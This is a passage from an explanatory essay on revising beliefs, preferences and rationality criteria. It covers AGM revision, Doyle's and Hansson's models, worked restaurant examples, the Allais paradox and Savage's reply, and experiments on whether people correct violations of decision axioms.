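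In AGM, the result of a revision always contains its input, so Gabbay and colleagues add T to the input to preserve it. One could instead put T among the old beliefs and revise by the translated input alone. The agent could then give up transitivity in an ordinary revision. A change in her criteria would be one more input, and the fixed criteria would be those of classical logic.

Gabbay and colleagues prove that their operator for the modal logic K, which places no conditions on accessibility, satisfies all eight AGM postulates for revision. Gabbay, Rodrigues and Russo's *Belief Revision in Non-Classical Logics* also applies the approach to logics with more than two truth values. Difficulties arise when the agent's logic and classical logic differ on what is consistent. A set of beliefs may be unacceptable in the agent's logic but have a consistent translation, so the classical operator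 does not repair it. Extra axioms can make the translation inconsistent, but then every sentence follows from it classically, and the operator may produce beliefs that make no sense as a revision in the original logic.

*Belief Revision About Logic*, a dissertation from the University of Auckland, develops several frameworks in the AGM tradition for revising views about which logical principles are correct. It also examines what guides such a revision if logic is supposed to guide revision in general.

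One answer goes back to W. V. Quine, who regarded logic as a deeply entrenched part of empirical science. Philosophers now call such views anti-exceptionalism about logic. Wright (2021), in *Making Exceptions*, divides Quine's version into two claims: logical principles are justified only by belonging to successful scientific theories, and any of them could in principle be rejected on empirical grounds. The best-known example is Hilary Putnam's proposal to replace classical logic with quantum logic to make sense of certain anomalies in quantum mechanics. Hartry Field argued that we could not gather evidence against certain basic logical rules. *Revising Logic* (2003) uses Putnam's proposal to reply that we can still have empirical reasons to change logic when the aim is to make better sense of evidence we already have.

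*Scrutinizing Anti-exceptionalism* denies that revisions happen in the same way in logic and in science, and Woods (2018), in *Against Reflective Equilibrium for Logical Theorizing*, sees limits to choosing our most general standards of implication as we choose other theories. To compare two theories with the evidence, we need a logic to work out what each implies. When the choice is between an old logic and a new one, using the old one may favour it unfairly, and using the new one means we have already made the change. Sometimes the two logics agree on every step of the comparison, which removes the problem, but this isn't guaranteed.

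The problem is less pressing for preferences. Tomas doesn't need transitive preferences to follow the argument about the coffee cups, but he might need them if he used his preferences to decide what to believe.

### Choosing revisions by preference

According to Doyle, the reasons for conservatism are economic, not logical, because beliefs are useful and can be hard to acquire, so losing them is wasteful. If so, a theory of revision should let an agent weigh the advantages and disadvantages herself and choose the resulting belief state she most prefers, as Doyle proposed rational agents do.

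AGM's standard method of contraction, or giving up a belief α, takes the largest subsets of the agent's beliefs that don't imply α, selects the best of these, and keeps only what they have in common. Doyle objects that what several best subsets have in common is often not itself one of the best. Suppose an agent has to give up "x and y" and holds x and y equally firmly. Under AGM, she gives up both, although giving up either one would be enough.

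To give up α, Doyle's agent considers every closed subset of her beliefs that lacks α and picks one she likes best. This guarantees only three of the six basic postulates, namely closure, inclusion and success. Doyle's example of unwelcome knowledge is Winston Smith in Orwell's *1984*, who knows facts that the state will torture him for revealing. If he prefers not to know them, he may drop them when he sets out to give up something he never believed, which violates vacuity. Recovery can fail because an agent may give up more than she has to, and equivalence can fail because she may break a tie differently on different occasions.

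Doyle also proves that all the AGM postulates for contraction hold again if the agent regards believing more as at least as good as believing less. The theorem seems to need slightly stronger assumptions. An agent who is indifferent between all belief states meets Doyle's condition but can still discard beliefs unnecessarily, so she has to strictly prefer believing more. She also has to break ties consistently, or giving up "x and y" and giving up "y and x" could produce different results.

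Vacuity, equivalence and recovery are therefore optional for an agent who cares about something other than having more beliefs. Success and inclusion are not optional in the same way, because Doyle builds them into the list of options. Doyle's model also has its own fixed criteria, since it closes the options under a fixed logic and requires the agent's preferences between them to be complete and transitive.

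Those conditions may be hard to meet. An agent might prefer beliefs that are more recent, more specific or from a better authority, but each of these criteria ranks only some of her options. Doyle and Michael Wellman adapted Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem to show that no general method of combining such partial rankings satisfies all five of a set of plausible conditions, one of which is that no single criterion always prevails. AGM has a similar requirement, since its revision operators correspond to complete and transitive rankings of possible worlds by plausibility. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) examines revision based on other kinds of order.

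Doyle also considers weakening the conditions on preferences. If an agent's preferences are incomplete, more belief states may count as best, and she can choose any of them. If her strict preferences form a cycle that includes every available state, none is best, and under Doyle's definition she keeps all her old beliefs, including the one she was trying to give up. This could happen to Tomas if he abandoned acyclicity for belief states as well as for restaurants. He might have good reason to give up a belief and three ways to do it, but prefer the second way to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

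## How could preferences and their criteria be revised together?

Friends sometimes tell a careful person to loosen up and worry less about whether her desires fit together. In a review of Hansson's 2001 book, Grüne-Yanoff gives this as a case where social pressure may change the consistency criteria themselves, and argues that no input in Hansson's sense can represent it. Hansson's operations leave T, the set of criteria, as it was. But Hansson's definitions of obeying T and of similarity work for any T, so a theorist can let T vary as well. Hansson does not propose the following two operations, but a theorist can construct them from the published definitions. The state is a pair ⟨R, T⟩, as in the enlarged model with 2⁵²¹ states:

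- To adopt a criterion, the agent adds it to T and moves to the relation closest to R that obeys the new T.
- To drop a criterion, the agent removes it from T and keeps R. A relation that obeys a longer list of criteria also obeys a shorter one, and nothing is closer to R than R itself.

These rules exclude most changes, unlike the labelled transitions of the enlarged model. Someone who reversed her whole ranking when she dropped a criterion would be a counterexample to the rules.

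### Adopting transitivity

Lena prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, but finds Afghan and Chinese equally good. Her preferences are acyclic but not transitive, because C ≽ A and A ≽ B hold while C ≽ B does not. A friend points out that this could cost her money. If she had a voucher for the Chinese restaurant, she would pay 10 cents to swap it for a Bangladeshi one and another 10 cents to swap that for an Afghan one. She would then have no objection to swapping the Afghan voucher for a Chinese one. That would leave her with a Chinese voucher again and 20 cents less. Lena is convinced and accepts transitivity.

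She can comply by changing a single comparison, in three ways:

| New ranking | Comparison that changes | Pairs lost | Pairs gained | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | A with C | ⟨C, A⟩ | None | 1 |
| B ≻ A ~ C | A with B | ⟨A, B⟩ | ⟨B, A⟩ | 2 |
| A ~ C ≻ B | B with C | ⟨B, C⟩ | ⟨C, B⟩ | 2 |

There are thirteen complete and transitive rankings of three alternatives, and the other ten are at distances of 2 to 5. Allowing gaps in a ranking doesn't produce a closer one either. The smallest change is therefore to give up the indifference and prefer Afghan food to Chinese.

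This result depends on counting pairs. A tie consists of two pairs, and Lena breaks it by losing one of them, whereas reversing a strict preference replaces one pair with another. If she counts changed comparisons instead, all three repairs are equally large changes. Both counts give the same result for the diner who came to prefer Chinese food to Afghan, as long as she ended with a strict ranking, because every comparison she changed was a reversal.

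It isn't obvious that ties should be easier to give up. Lena may be surer that she enjoys Afghan and Chinese food equally than that she likes Bangladeshi food better than Chinese. A priority index could allow for this by loosening only the comparison of B with C, which would result in A ~ C ≻ B. But in the earlier cases the index came from the experience behind the new preference, such as a dreadful dinner at the Afghan restaurant. The argument about the vouchers shows only that Lena's three comparisons don't fit together, and gives her no reason to suspect one of them more than the others.

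### Dropping it again

Some months later Lena reads about the thousand cups of coffee and gives up transitivity. Her preferences don't have to change, because the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C is still acyclic. She keeps A ≻ C and doesn't return to her old indifference, so she ends up with her original criteria but different preferences.

If Mira instead drops transitivity and later takes it back, with no other input in between, her preferences stay the same throughout. For single preferences, this is the order that causes trouble, because giving up A ≻ C and then taking it back can leave her without A ≻ B. Grüne-Yanoff's review therefore criticises Hansson's contraction for satisfying the recovery postulate. Recovery does hold for criteria, because dropping a criterion removes no preferences.

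The order of events also matters when a change in criteria occurs alongside an ordinary input. Suppose Omar starts with A ≻ B ≻ C and accepts only acyclicity. Over a week, he comes to find Afghan and Chinese food equally good and also to accept transitivity.

- If the indifference comes first, he has A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ~ C, exactly like Lena. Transitivity then leads him back to A ≻ B ≻ C, and the indifference is gone.
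- If transitivity comes first, it changes nothing, because his ranking is already transitive. When he then puts A level with C, he has to move B. He can put it above both, below both or level with both, or leave it unranked, and all four results are at distance 3.

Omar starts from the same ranking and receives the same two inputs in both cases. He ends up preferring Afghan food to Chinese in one case and indifferent between them in the other, because each operation gives priority to the latest input.

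Another way to model dropping a criterion is to let Lena contract by transitivity once it is no longer in T, as Hansson's agents contract by a sentence. She would add to her state a relation that violates transitivity. If her preferences have to stay complete, the closest such relation to A ≻ B ≻ C is the one she started with, A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ~ C. Her state would then contain both relations, so she would be unsettled about whether Afghan food is better than Chinese or just as good. But this operation suits someone who doubts that her own preferences are transitive, while Lena only doubts that they have to be.

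### What the agent stores

So far, Lena's state has contained all her preferences. If she stores only those that she did not derive from others, the round trip ends differently:

| | All preferences stored | Only underived preferences stored |
|---|---|---|
| At first | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ~ C | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ~ C |
| After adopting transitivity | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ≻ C | A ≻ B, B ≻ C (A ≻ C follows) |
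| After dropping it | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ≻ C | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, and no view about A and C |

In the right-hand column, she deletes the indifference when she adopts transitivity, but deleting either of her other two stored judgements would also remove the conflict. If she deletes A ≻ B, the remaining two imply B ≻ A, and if she deletes B ≻ C, they imply C ≻ B. The three possible deletions lead to the same three rankings as before, but each ranking now requires one deletion, which restores the tie that counting pairs had broken.

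Lena does not recover her indifference between A and C in either column. To recover it, she would need a record of the judgements she had set aside. For instance, she could keep every judgement she has made and derive her current ranking from them and her current criteria. Dropping transitivity would then restore A ~ C automatically.

Whether the indifference should come back depends on what it was based on. If Lena enjoyed the two kinds of food equally and still does, she still has her reason for the indifference, and only transitivity kept her from acting on it. But if the conflict made her think harder about the two restaurants and she noticed that the Afghan cooking was better, she has a reason for A ≻ C that doesn't depend on transitivity, and restoring the indifference would be a mistake. We can't distinguish these cases from a list of her comparisons, since the list doesn't include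 her reasons.

### When either can give way

Lena's change began with a criterion, so she didn't have to choose between giving up that criterion and giving up some of her preferences. That choice does arise when the change begins with an ordinary preference. Suppose Mira ranks A ≻ B ≻ C, comes to prefer C to A, and is willing to give up criteria as well as preferences. As long as her preferences stay complete, the smallest change in them is still 4 if she keeps all her criteria, 3 if she gives up transitivity, and 2 if she also gives up acyclicity.

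To choose among these options by total change, she needs to give the loss of each criterion a weight in the same units as changes to her preferences. If the weight is t for transitivity and a for acyclicity, the total is 4 for keeping both criteria, 3 + t for giving up transitivity alone, and 2 + t + a for giving up both. If the two weights are equal, she should give up both criteria when the weight is below 1 and keep both when it is above 1. All three options tie when it is 1. She gives up transitivity alone only if t is less than 1 and a is greater than 1.

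The number of criteria she gives up depends on how she writes them down, so it is a poor measure of how much weight the change should carry. Transitivity implies acyclicity, so a list with only transitivity imposes the same requirements as a list with both, but abandoning the shorter list counts as one change instead of two.

The number of preference relations that a set of criteria permits is a measure that doesn't depend on how the criteria are worded. Three restaurants have 27 complete preference relations, of which 25 are acyclic and 13 transitive. Giving up transitivity but keeping acyclicity permits 12 more relations, and giving up acyclicity as well adds another 2. By this measure, giving up acyclicity is the smaller change, although most people would give up transitivity first. The numbers also change with the number of alternatives. Four restaurants have 729 complete relations, of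 which 543 are acyclic and 75 transitive, so giving up transitivity alone now permits 468 more. Mira's smallest repair within the old criteria still has a distance of 4 if the fourth restaurant is at the bottom of her ranking. If she weighs distance against added relations at a fixed rate, she might give up transitivity when there are three restaurants and keep it when there are four, even though the fourth has no part in the conflict.

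Worse, if we measure a change in criteria by counting permitted relations, the smallest change that accommodates Mira's new preference among three restaurants is to permit one more relation, the cycle she now has. She would then accept transitivity for everyone's preferences except her own current ones, and a criterion that gains an exception whenever someone violates it rules nothing out.

Mira could insist that criteria be general and not mention particular restaurants. The smallest general change then permits two more relations, the cycle A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A and its reverse. But no one would choose the new criteria for their own sake. They would permit the cycle, which a dealer can exploit even if Mira refuses every swap she doesn't strictly prefer, yet still forbid A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ~ C, which a dealer can exploit only if she agrees to swap things she finds equally good.

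Mira could also avoid weighing her preferences against her criteria by always revising the same one. The usual models keep the criteria and revise the preferences. If she always kept her preferences instead, she would abandon transitivity the first time they conflicted with it, so it would never lead her to change a preference.

The commitment-based theory offers a way between these extremes if we extend it to criteria. When Mira moved to C ≻ A ≻ B, she gave up a commitment of 3 to A ≻ C and a commitment of 2 to B ≻ C. If she accepted the cycle instead, she would give up only the commitment of 3, plus her commitment to the criteria that the cycle violates. She should accept the cycle if her commitment to those criteria is less than 2.

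The number of comparisons an agent would have to reverse is a strange basis for giving up a general principle. Grüne-Yanoff mentions a favourite lunch spot with 23 items on the menu. If a customer ranks all 23 and then comes to prefer the last item to the first, transitivity requires her to reverse at least 22 comparisons, including the one that started the change. With three restaurants, the same kind of change requires only 2 reversals. An agent with a moderate commitment to transitivity would therefore keep it when choosing a restaurant and abandon it when choosing from the menu, even though the length of a menu doesn't seem to bear on whether preferences ought to be transitive.

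It may, however, be relevant to whether transitive preferences are worth the trouble. If so, the agent needs a standard for judging what the criteria are worth to her, and neither her preferences between dishes nor the criteria themselves provide one.

### Criteria that depend on costs

Hansson (1996), in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, derives criteria from the principles that the logic of preference should reflect the cases in which preferences guide choice, and that agents should not spend too much effort comparing options. Guiding a single decision requires much less than completeness and transitivity. A diner who prefers the Afghan restaurant to the other three in town can decide where to eat tonight even if her preferences among those three form a cycle (B ≻ C, C ≻ D and D ≻ B).

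If the Afghan restaurant closes for August, she has no best option left, because each of the other three is worse than another of them. Hansson shows that completeness and transitivity follow if the same preferences must still guide choice after any reduction in the set of alternatives. One way to derive both properties is to place two requirements on every reduced list. Some option must be best, meaning at least as good as all the others, and any option at least as good as a best one must also be best. Completeness follows because, in a list of two, one option must be at least as good as the other. For transitivity, suppose that X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, but Z ≻ X. In a list of these three, X can't be best because Z is better. If Y were best, X would be too, and if Z were best, Y would be too. So none of them is best, which violates the first requirement.

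How much of this an agent needs depends on her circumstances. In the version of the ketchup case in Grüne-Yanoff's review, the shopper prefers brand A to brands B and C, so she needs to compare B with C only if A might be unavailable. Suppose the better of B and C is worth €2 more to her than the other, and she would pay 30 cents to avoid the trouble of tasting both. Picking one blindly loses her €1 on average. If there is a 10% chance that she will have to choose between them, tasting saves her 10 cents on average, which doesn't justify the trouble. If the chance rises to 50%, tasting saves her 50 cents on average, so she should rank them.

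The shopper only needs to learn that the shop often runs out of brand A. This is an ordinary belief that a Bayesian model can take as an input. It changes which criteria are reasonable for her, even though nobody has argued for or against completeness. On this approach, the natural order for a joint revision is that the agent updates her beliefs about what she will have to choose from, works out which criteria are worth satisfying, and then adjusts her preferences to satisfy them. The benefits and drawbacks of satisfying the criteria also provide a basis for the exchange rate that Mira lacked.

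Grüne-Yanoff objects that this could lead to an infinite regress. There is no objective measure of what the shopper gains from a more complete ranking, so she has to evaluate the gain herself, by ranking the ways she could arrange her preferences. That second ranking also needs criteria, which would have to come from another evaluation. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that the justification has to remain informal, and that intuitions about what is advantageous may be as vague as intuitions about the criteria.

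Hansson's result suggests a partial reply. The shopper only has to decide whether to taste the ketchup, and the criteria for guiding a single decision are weak. She doesn't need a complete and transitive ranking of all possible ways to organise her preferences. The regress might therefore end in criteria so modest that few people would dispute them, but those criteria would still be assumptions of the theory.

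### Criteria that depend on aims

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argues that nobody can assess the consistency of choices without knowing what the chooser is trying to do, because consistency depends on something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms.

Sen's target includes property α, which requires that someone who chooses an option from a menu also be willing to choose it from any shorter menu that still contains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest. When her host offers the last apple in the basket, she politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. She would choose the apple from the longer menu but not from the shorter one, which violates property α. Yet nothing seems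 wrong with her choices, since she wants an apple but doesn't want to take the last piece of fruit.

Menus can also carry information. A visitor is happy to stay at a friend's house for tea, but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding an option that the visitor doesn't want changes the choice between having tea and going home, because the offer reveals something about the friend.

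An ordinary input can change what counts as consistent in cases like these. Suppose Erna's host mentions that there is another bowl of apples in the kitchen. Taking the apple from the basket would then no longer deprive anyone of fruit. If she still refuses the apple when it is alone in the basket but takes it when there is also an orange, politeness no longer explains the difference, and the same choices as before now look inconsistent.

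One could save property α by redescribing the options, so that "the last piece of fruit" and "an apple from a basket with an orange in it" are different alternatives. But as with Tomas's restaurants, unlimited redescription would make any choices consistent. Deciding which differences matter requires knowing that Erna cares about politeness and not, say, the colour of the basket, which is the kind of external information Sen has in mind.

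Another essay by Sen, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, includes the independence axiom and the sure-thing principle among the conditions that need an external reference, so his argument covers criteria for gambles as well as for menus. Sen accepts that theorists have practical reasons to use such conditions, and objects only to defending or interpreting them without mentioning the agent's aims.

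In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) respond by bringing the norms into the theory. They specify which options a norm excludes from which menus, and the agent chooses the best of what remains. Erna can then rank the apple above the orange and the orange above nothing. When the apple is the last piece of fruit, the norm excludes it, so she takes nothing. When she hears about the bowl in the kitchen, the norm no longer excludes the apple, and her ranking stays the same.

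This treats Erna's norms as a changing input to a fixed model, which always requires her to choose the best option the norms permit. As with the labelled dinners, the model explains her choices only if we can identify the norms without looking at those choices.

Tomas fits neither account easily. He learned nothing from the coffee cups about which restaurants might close, and his aims in going out to dinner haven't changed. He could use Hansson's approach to judge whether transitive preferences are worth having, but even if he decided that they are, he could still deny that a person without them is being irrational.

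## When choices conflict with an axiom, which do people give up?

Tomas gave up transitivity while his preferences still satisfied it. Someone whose choices already violate a criterion is in a harder position. She can change the choices, give up the criterion, or live with the conflict. The best-known case concerns independence and began with a disagreement between Leonard Savage and the French economist Maurice Allais at a conference in Paris in 1952.

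### The Allais choices

Allais's example consists of two choices between gambles. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the prizes in millions of francs. The first choice is between these two:

- Gamble 1: 100 for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100, and a 1% chance of nothing.

The other choice is between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of 100, and otherwise nothing.
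- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of 500, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose gambles 1 and 4. Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune, which they would risk missing with gamble 2. They will probably win nothing with either gamble 3 or gamble 4, so a prize five times as large seems worth a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower.

Expected utility theory rules out this combination. Let u(x) be the utility of winning x. Choosing gamble 1 over gamble 2 means that

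u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.89 · u(100) + 0.01 · u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 · u(100) from both sides gives

0.11 · u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0)

Choosing gamble 4 over gamble 3 means that

0.10 · u(500) + 0.90 · u(0) > 0.11 · u(100) + 0.89 · u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 · u(0) gives

0.10 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0) > 0.11 · u(100)

which contradicts the earlier result. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning 100 has a utility of 1, choosing gamble 1 implies that 500 is worth less than 1.1, and choosing gamble 4 implies that it is worth more.

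When Allais presented him with choices like these, Savage violated his own theory. In his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* he explained how he had reconsidered. He imagined a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, which in Allais's francs looks like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Gamble 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
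| Gamble 4 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If Savage draws one of tickets 12 to 100, it makes no difference whether he chose gamble 1 or 2, or gamble 3 or 4. Only tickets 1 to 11 matter, and on those tickets both pairs offer the same choice between a certain 100 and ten chances in eleven of 500. Savage found that he preferred the certain 100, so he kept gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. He wrote that in switching he had corrected an error.

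Someone who keeps gambles 1 and 4 has to reject some criterion, but it need not be independence. As Mongin points out, blaming independence requires a further assumption, namely that a gamble in two stages is equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. Consider an 11% chance of getting to play for 500, with ten chances in eleven of winning it. Overall, this gives a 10% chance of 500, just like gamble 4. A person who would rather have a certain 100 than play for 500 must, by independence, prefer gamble 3 to this two-stage gamble. She can still prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3 in either of two ways:

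- She denies that the two-stage gamble is equivalent to gamble 4.
- She accepts that they are equally good and gives up transitivity, since she prefers gamble 4 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to the two-stage gamble.

*Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests refocusing the dispute between Savage and Allais on these two criteria. We can't tell from her choices alone which one she has given up.

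### Allais's conclusion

Allais thought the mistake was in the axiom. According to Mongin, he meant his example as an argument about "the rational man", not as a prediction about ordinary people. He claimed that very prudent people choose gambles 1 and 4, and that at least some of them can calculate with probabilities. If people who are rational by other standards knowingly violate independence, then independence can hardly be a requirement of rationality.

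Mongin proposes to build experiments on this idea. Experimenters would record subjects' reflective judgements as well as their choices, use the judgements to identify the rational subjects, and see which decision rules those subjects endorse. Such experiments could settle the dispute only if experimenters identified the rational subjects without relying on independence, because otherwise Savage could exclude everyone who rejects the axiom and Allais could exclude everyone who insists on it.

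Historians disagree about what Allais was doing. In *A history of the Allais paradox*, Heukelom (2014) argues that Allais treated every axiom as an empirical claim that observations can refute directly, whereas Savage worked with generalised characterisations. Mongin instead reads the two men as arguing about the same question, how a rational person chooses.

Savage did not regard his axioms as beyond revision either. Zappia studied Savage's private correspondence about a later counterexample, by Daniel Ellsberg, and found that Savage would have carefully considered a more realistic set of axioms if his critics could provide one. So a counterexample alone was not enough to make him change his axioms.

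### Savage's correction as reasoning

Thinking about an axiom doesn't necessarily change a preference. Suppose Savage had reasoned, "Rationality requires my preferences to satisfy independence. They don't, so I ought to change one of them." His conclusion would be a belief about his preferences, and he could hold it while still preferring gamble 4, just as people believe they ought to want to exercise and still don't want to. The philosopher John Broome has criticised arguments that assume people can reach rationality by reasoning.

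On Broome's own account, reasoning leads from some attitudes directly to others. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, comes to believe that the match is off. She doesn't have to think about her beliefs or about logic. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, analyse the structure of Savage's reply and argue that it escapes Broome's criticism. In terms of the tickets, his reasoning might go as follows:

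1. On tickets 1 to 11, I prefer a certain 100 to ten chances in eleven of 500.
2. On tickets 12 to 100, gambles 3 and 4 pay the same.
3. So I prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4.

None of these lines mentions independence, but Savage relies on it to move to line 3, and he can make that move only if he is already disposed to reason that way. He must also have a preference about tickets 1 to 11 that doesn't depend on what the other 89 tickets pay. Allais's prudent person can object that line 1 leaves out something that matters to her. When the other tickets pay 100, she wants 100 on tickets 1 to 11 as well, because it makes her fortune certain. When they pay nothing, she has no certainty to protect and would rather try for 500.

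Savage switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 because, when he considered tickets 1 to 11 separately, he still wanted the certain 100. Reaching line 3 gave him a new preference without removing the old one, so he also had to give up his preference for gamble 4. Someone who felt surer about preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 could instead infer that they would rather try for 500 on tickets 1 to 11, and then switch from gamble 1 to gamble 2.

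This model therefore explains how a person becomes consistent with a criterion she already uses in her reasoning, much as Lena had to repair her preferences once she had accepted transitivity, but not how she comes to accept or abandon the criterion. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage's reply doesn't support the view that behavioural scientists can identify and counteract errors in other people's choices. An observer who sees someone choose gambles 1 and 4 doesn't know whether she would make the move to line 3. If she wouldn't, her own reasoning gives her no grounds to call her choices an error.

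### Arguing with people about their choices

Baccelli and Hartmann quote Savage's remark that the sure-thing principle, his version of independence, finds "such ready acceptance". Experimenters have since tested whether people accept the principle and what they do when they discover they have violated it.

MacCrimmon (1968) gave people decisions designed to produce violations of several axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite this experiment and a later one by MacCrimmon and Larsson as early evidence that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. They also note that the early experiments had small samples and weak or no incentives, and that the experimenters often guided the discussion. A subject talking to an expert on decision theory may agree out of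 embarrassment.

Slovic and Tversky (1974) had subjects make a pair of Allais choices and then read a written argument against what they had chosen. Those who had violated independence read Savage's argument, and those who had satisfied it read Allais's. When they chose again, the most common pattern was still to violate independence. But there were only 29 subjects, and the gambles were hypothetical.

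According to Bayle and colleagues, Humphrey and Kruse have since replicated and extended this result in two larger experiments. The one they published in 2024, "Who accepts Savage's axiom now?", had 147 subjects, who made their choices online and could win real money. The results were as follows:

| Before the argument | Argument they read | Satisfied independence afterwards | Violated it afterwards |
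|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied independence (87) | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| Violated independence (60) | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

The number of people violating the axiom barely changed, from 60 to 61, although 65 people switched between violating and satisfying it. At first, the violations were divided about equally between Allais's pattern and its reverse (choosing gambles 2 and 3). Afterwards, 50 people had Allais's pattern and only 11 had the reverse, for which Humphrey and Kruse know of no justification. So people corrected many of the reverse violations, while others adopted the pattern that Allais defended.

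Humphrey and Kruse conclude that it can be reasonable to violate the sure-thing principle. They also conclude that Allais's argument is more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people switched from satisfying independence to Allais's pattern and only 16 switched the other way. But more people read Allais's argument, and the switching rates don't show that either argument was clearly more persuasive. Of the 87 people who read Allais's argument, 31 (36%) switched. The paper's figures imply that at most 42 people started with Allais's pattern and read Savage's argument, so at least 38% of them switched.

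Their subjects also saw the gambles on screen as numbered tickets from the beginning, and 75 of the 100 tickets paid the same whichever gamble they chose. This arrangement had led Savage to change his mind, yet 41% of the subjects violated independence.

But layout can affect choices without changing anyone's view of independence. An experiment in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* eliminated the Allais pattern by splitting outcomes, for example by listing an 11% chance of 100 and an 89% chance of 100 instead of a certain 100. This worked even when the probabilities did not make the common component easier to notice. Savage's tickets also split the outcomes, so a person who changes her choice after seeing them may have recognised that independence applies, or she may just be responding to the different layout.

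### Choosing the axioms first

If we want to know whether people give up an axiom, it helps to know whether they accepted it to begin with. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, before giving them any gambles. The experiment had three stages:

1. Subjects saw a series of rules and decided, for each one, whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. For example, if a subject chose A over B and B over C, the transitivity rule would choose A over C for her. Coloured circles stood for the gambles, which the subjects had not yet seen.
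2. They made 33 choices between gambles that had produced violations in earlier research.
3. If their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they saw the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Any of these decisions could determine what a subject earned. The rules included six axioms and six control rules that prescribed the opposite, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Subjects selected the axioms about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10%, so they weren't just agreeing to every rule they saw.

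Accepting an axiom did not help subjects follow it. They violated the axioms they had selected 30% of the time and the ones they had not selected 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 468 conflicts between an axiom and a set of choices, subjects resolved 47% by changing the choices to fit the axiom and 13% by dropping the axiom. They left 37% unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices that subjects changed as mistakes by the subjects' own standards.

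But a person who has signed up to a rule may want to comply with it for that reason alone. The control rules test for this, because she would then also change her choices to fit a rule that makes no sense. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data for each axiom separately and corrected for individual subjects contributing many conflicts. Subjects complied with the axiom significantly more than with its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and property α (the condition that Erna violated when she refused the last apple). Independence was not one of them, and in Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment on independence, with 500 participants, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31%.

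For some of the other axioms, too few choices conflicted with the control rule for a useful comparison. One axiom required subjects to choose the same way when they faced the same pair twice. Subjects corrected their choices in 79% of the conflicts with this axiom, but only seven conflicts involved its opposite, the control rule.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment on property α with 451 participants. On average, people who had selected the rule and violated it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This supports Nielsen and Rehbeck's claim that people treat violations of property α as mistakes more than they do violations of its opposite, though most violations remained uncorrected. Fifty-one percent of the participants had selected the opposite rule, which suggests many of them didn't understand it or weren't paying attention.

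### Counting the people who never accepted the axiom

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed the design and got nearly the opposite result. They dropped the control rules because absurd alternatives might make the axioms look better. They used gambles in which a subject might violate an axiom to avoid regret. In the last stage, they showed subjects all their choices relevant to an axiom together, including those that satisfied it. They also counted subjects who had not endorsed the axiom.

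Their main analysis covers 237 subjects at the University of Bonn and four axioms, giving 948 subject-axiom pairs. They call a violation a mistake if the subject corrected it and ended up endorsing the axiom, and intentional if she kept violating the axiom and ended up not endorsing it. A quarter of the pairs fit one of these descriptions, and 70% of those were intentional violations.

The two experiments share three axioms. Dominance requires choosing a gamble if, for every amount, it is at least as likely as the other gamble to pay that amount or more, and for some amount it is more likely to. Branch independence says that a preference between two gambles should not reverse when a component they share is replaced by another shared component. This is the form of independence that the Allais choices violate most directly, because replacing the 89% chance of 100 in both gambles 1 and 2 with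 an 89% chance of nothing yields gambles 3 and 4.

| Axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck: selected at the start | Conflicts in which subjects changed choices / dropped axiom | Herweg and colleagues: endorsed at the start | Clear violations that were intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% / 5% | 68% | 73% |
| Dominance | 90% | 29% / 21% | 83% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 55% / 0% | 40% | 91% |
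| Independence | 83% | 34% / 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Property α | 83% | 78% / 2% | not tested | not tested |

Of the axioms that both experiments tested, Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects in Ohio were least willing to change their choices to satisfy dominance, whereas Herweg and colleagues' subjects in Bonn defended violations of dominance least often. No one in Ohio dropped branch independence while keeping the choices that violated it, though there were only 22 conflicts. In Bonn, almost every clear violation of branch independence was intentional. Because the two rankings differ, the figures probably depend at least as much on the gambles as on how much people value each axiom. Herweg and colleagues suggest that the Ohio layout encouraged subjects to compare the gambles line by line, which led them to choose the dominated one. When they used that layout for their own gambles with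 112 other subjects, nobody violated dominance, and most clear violations of transitivity and branch independence were still intentional.

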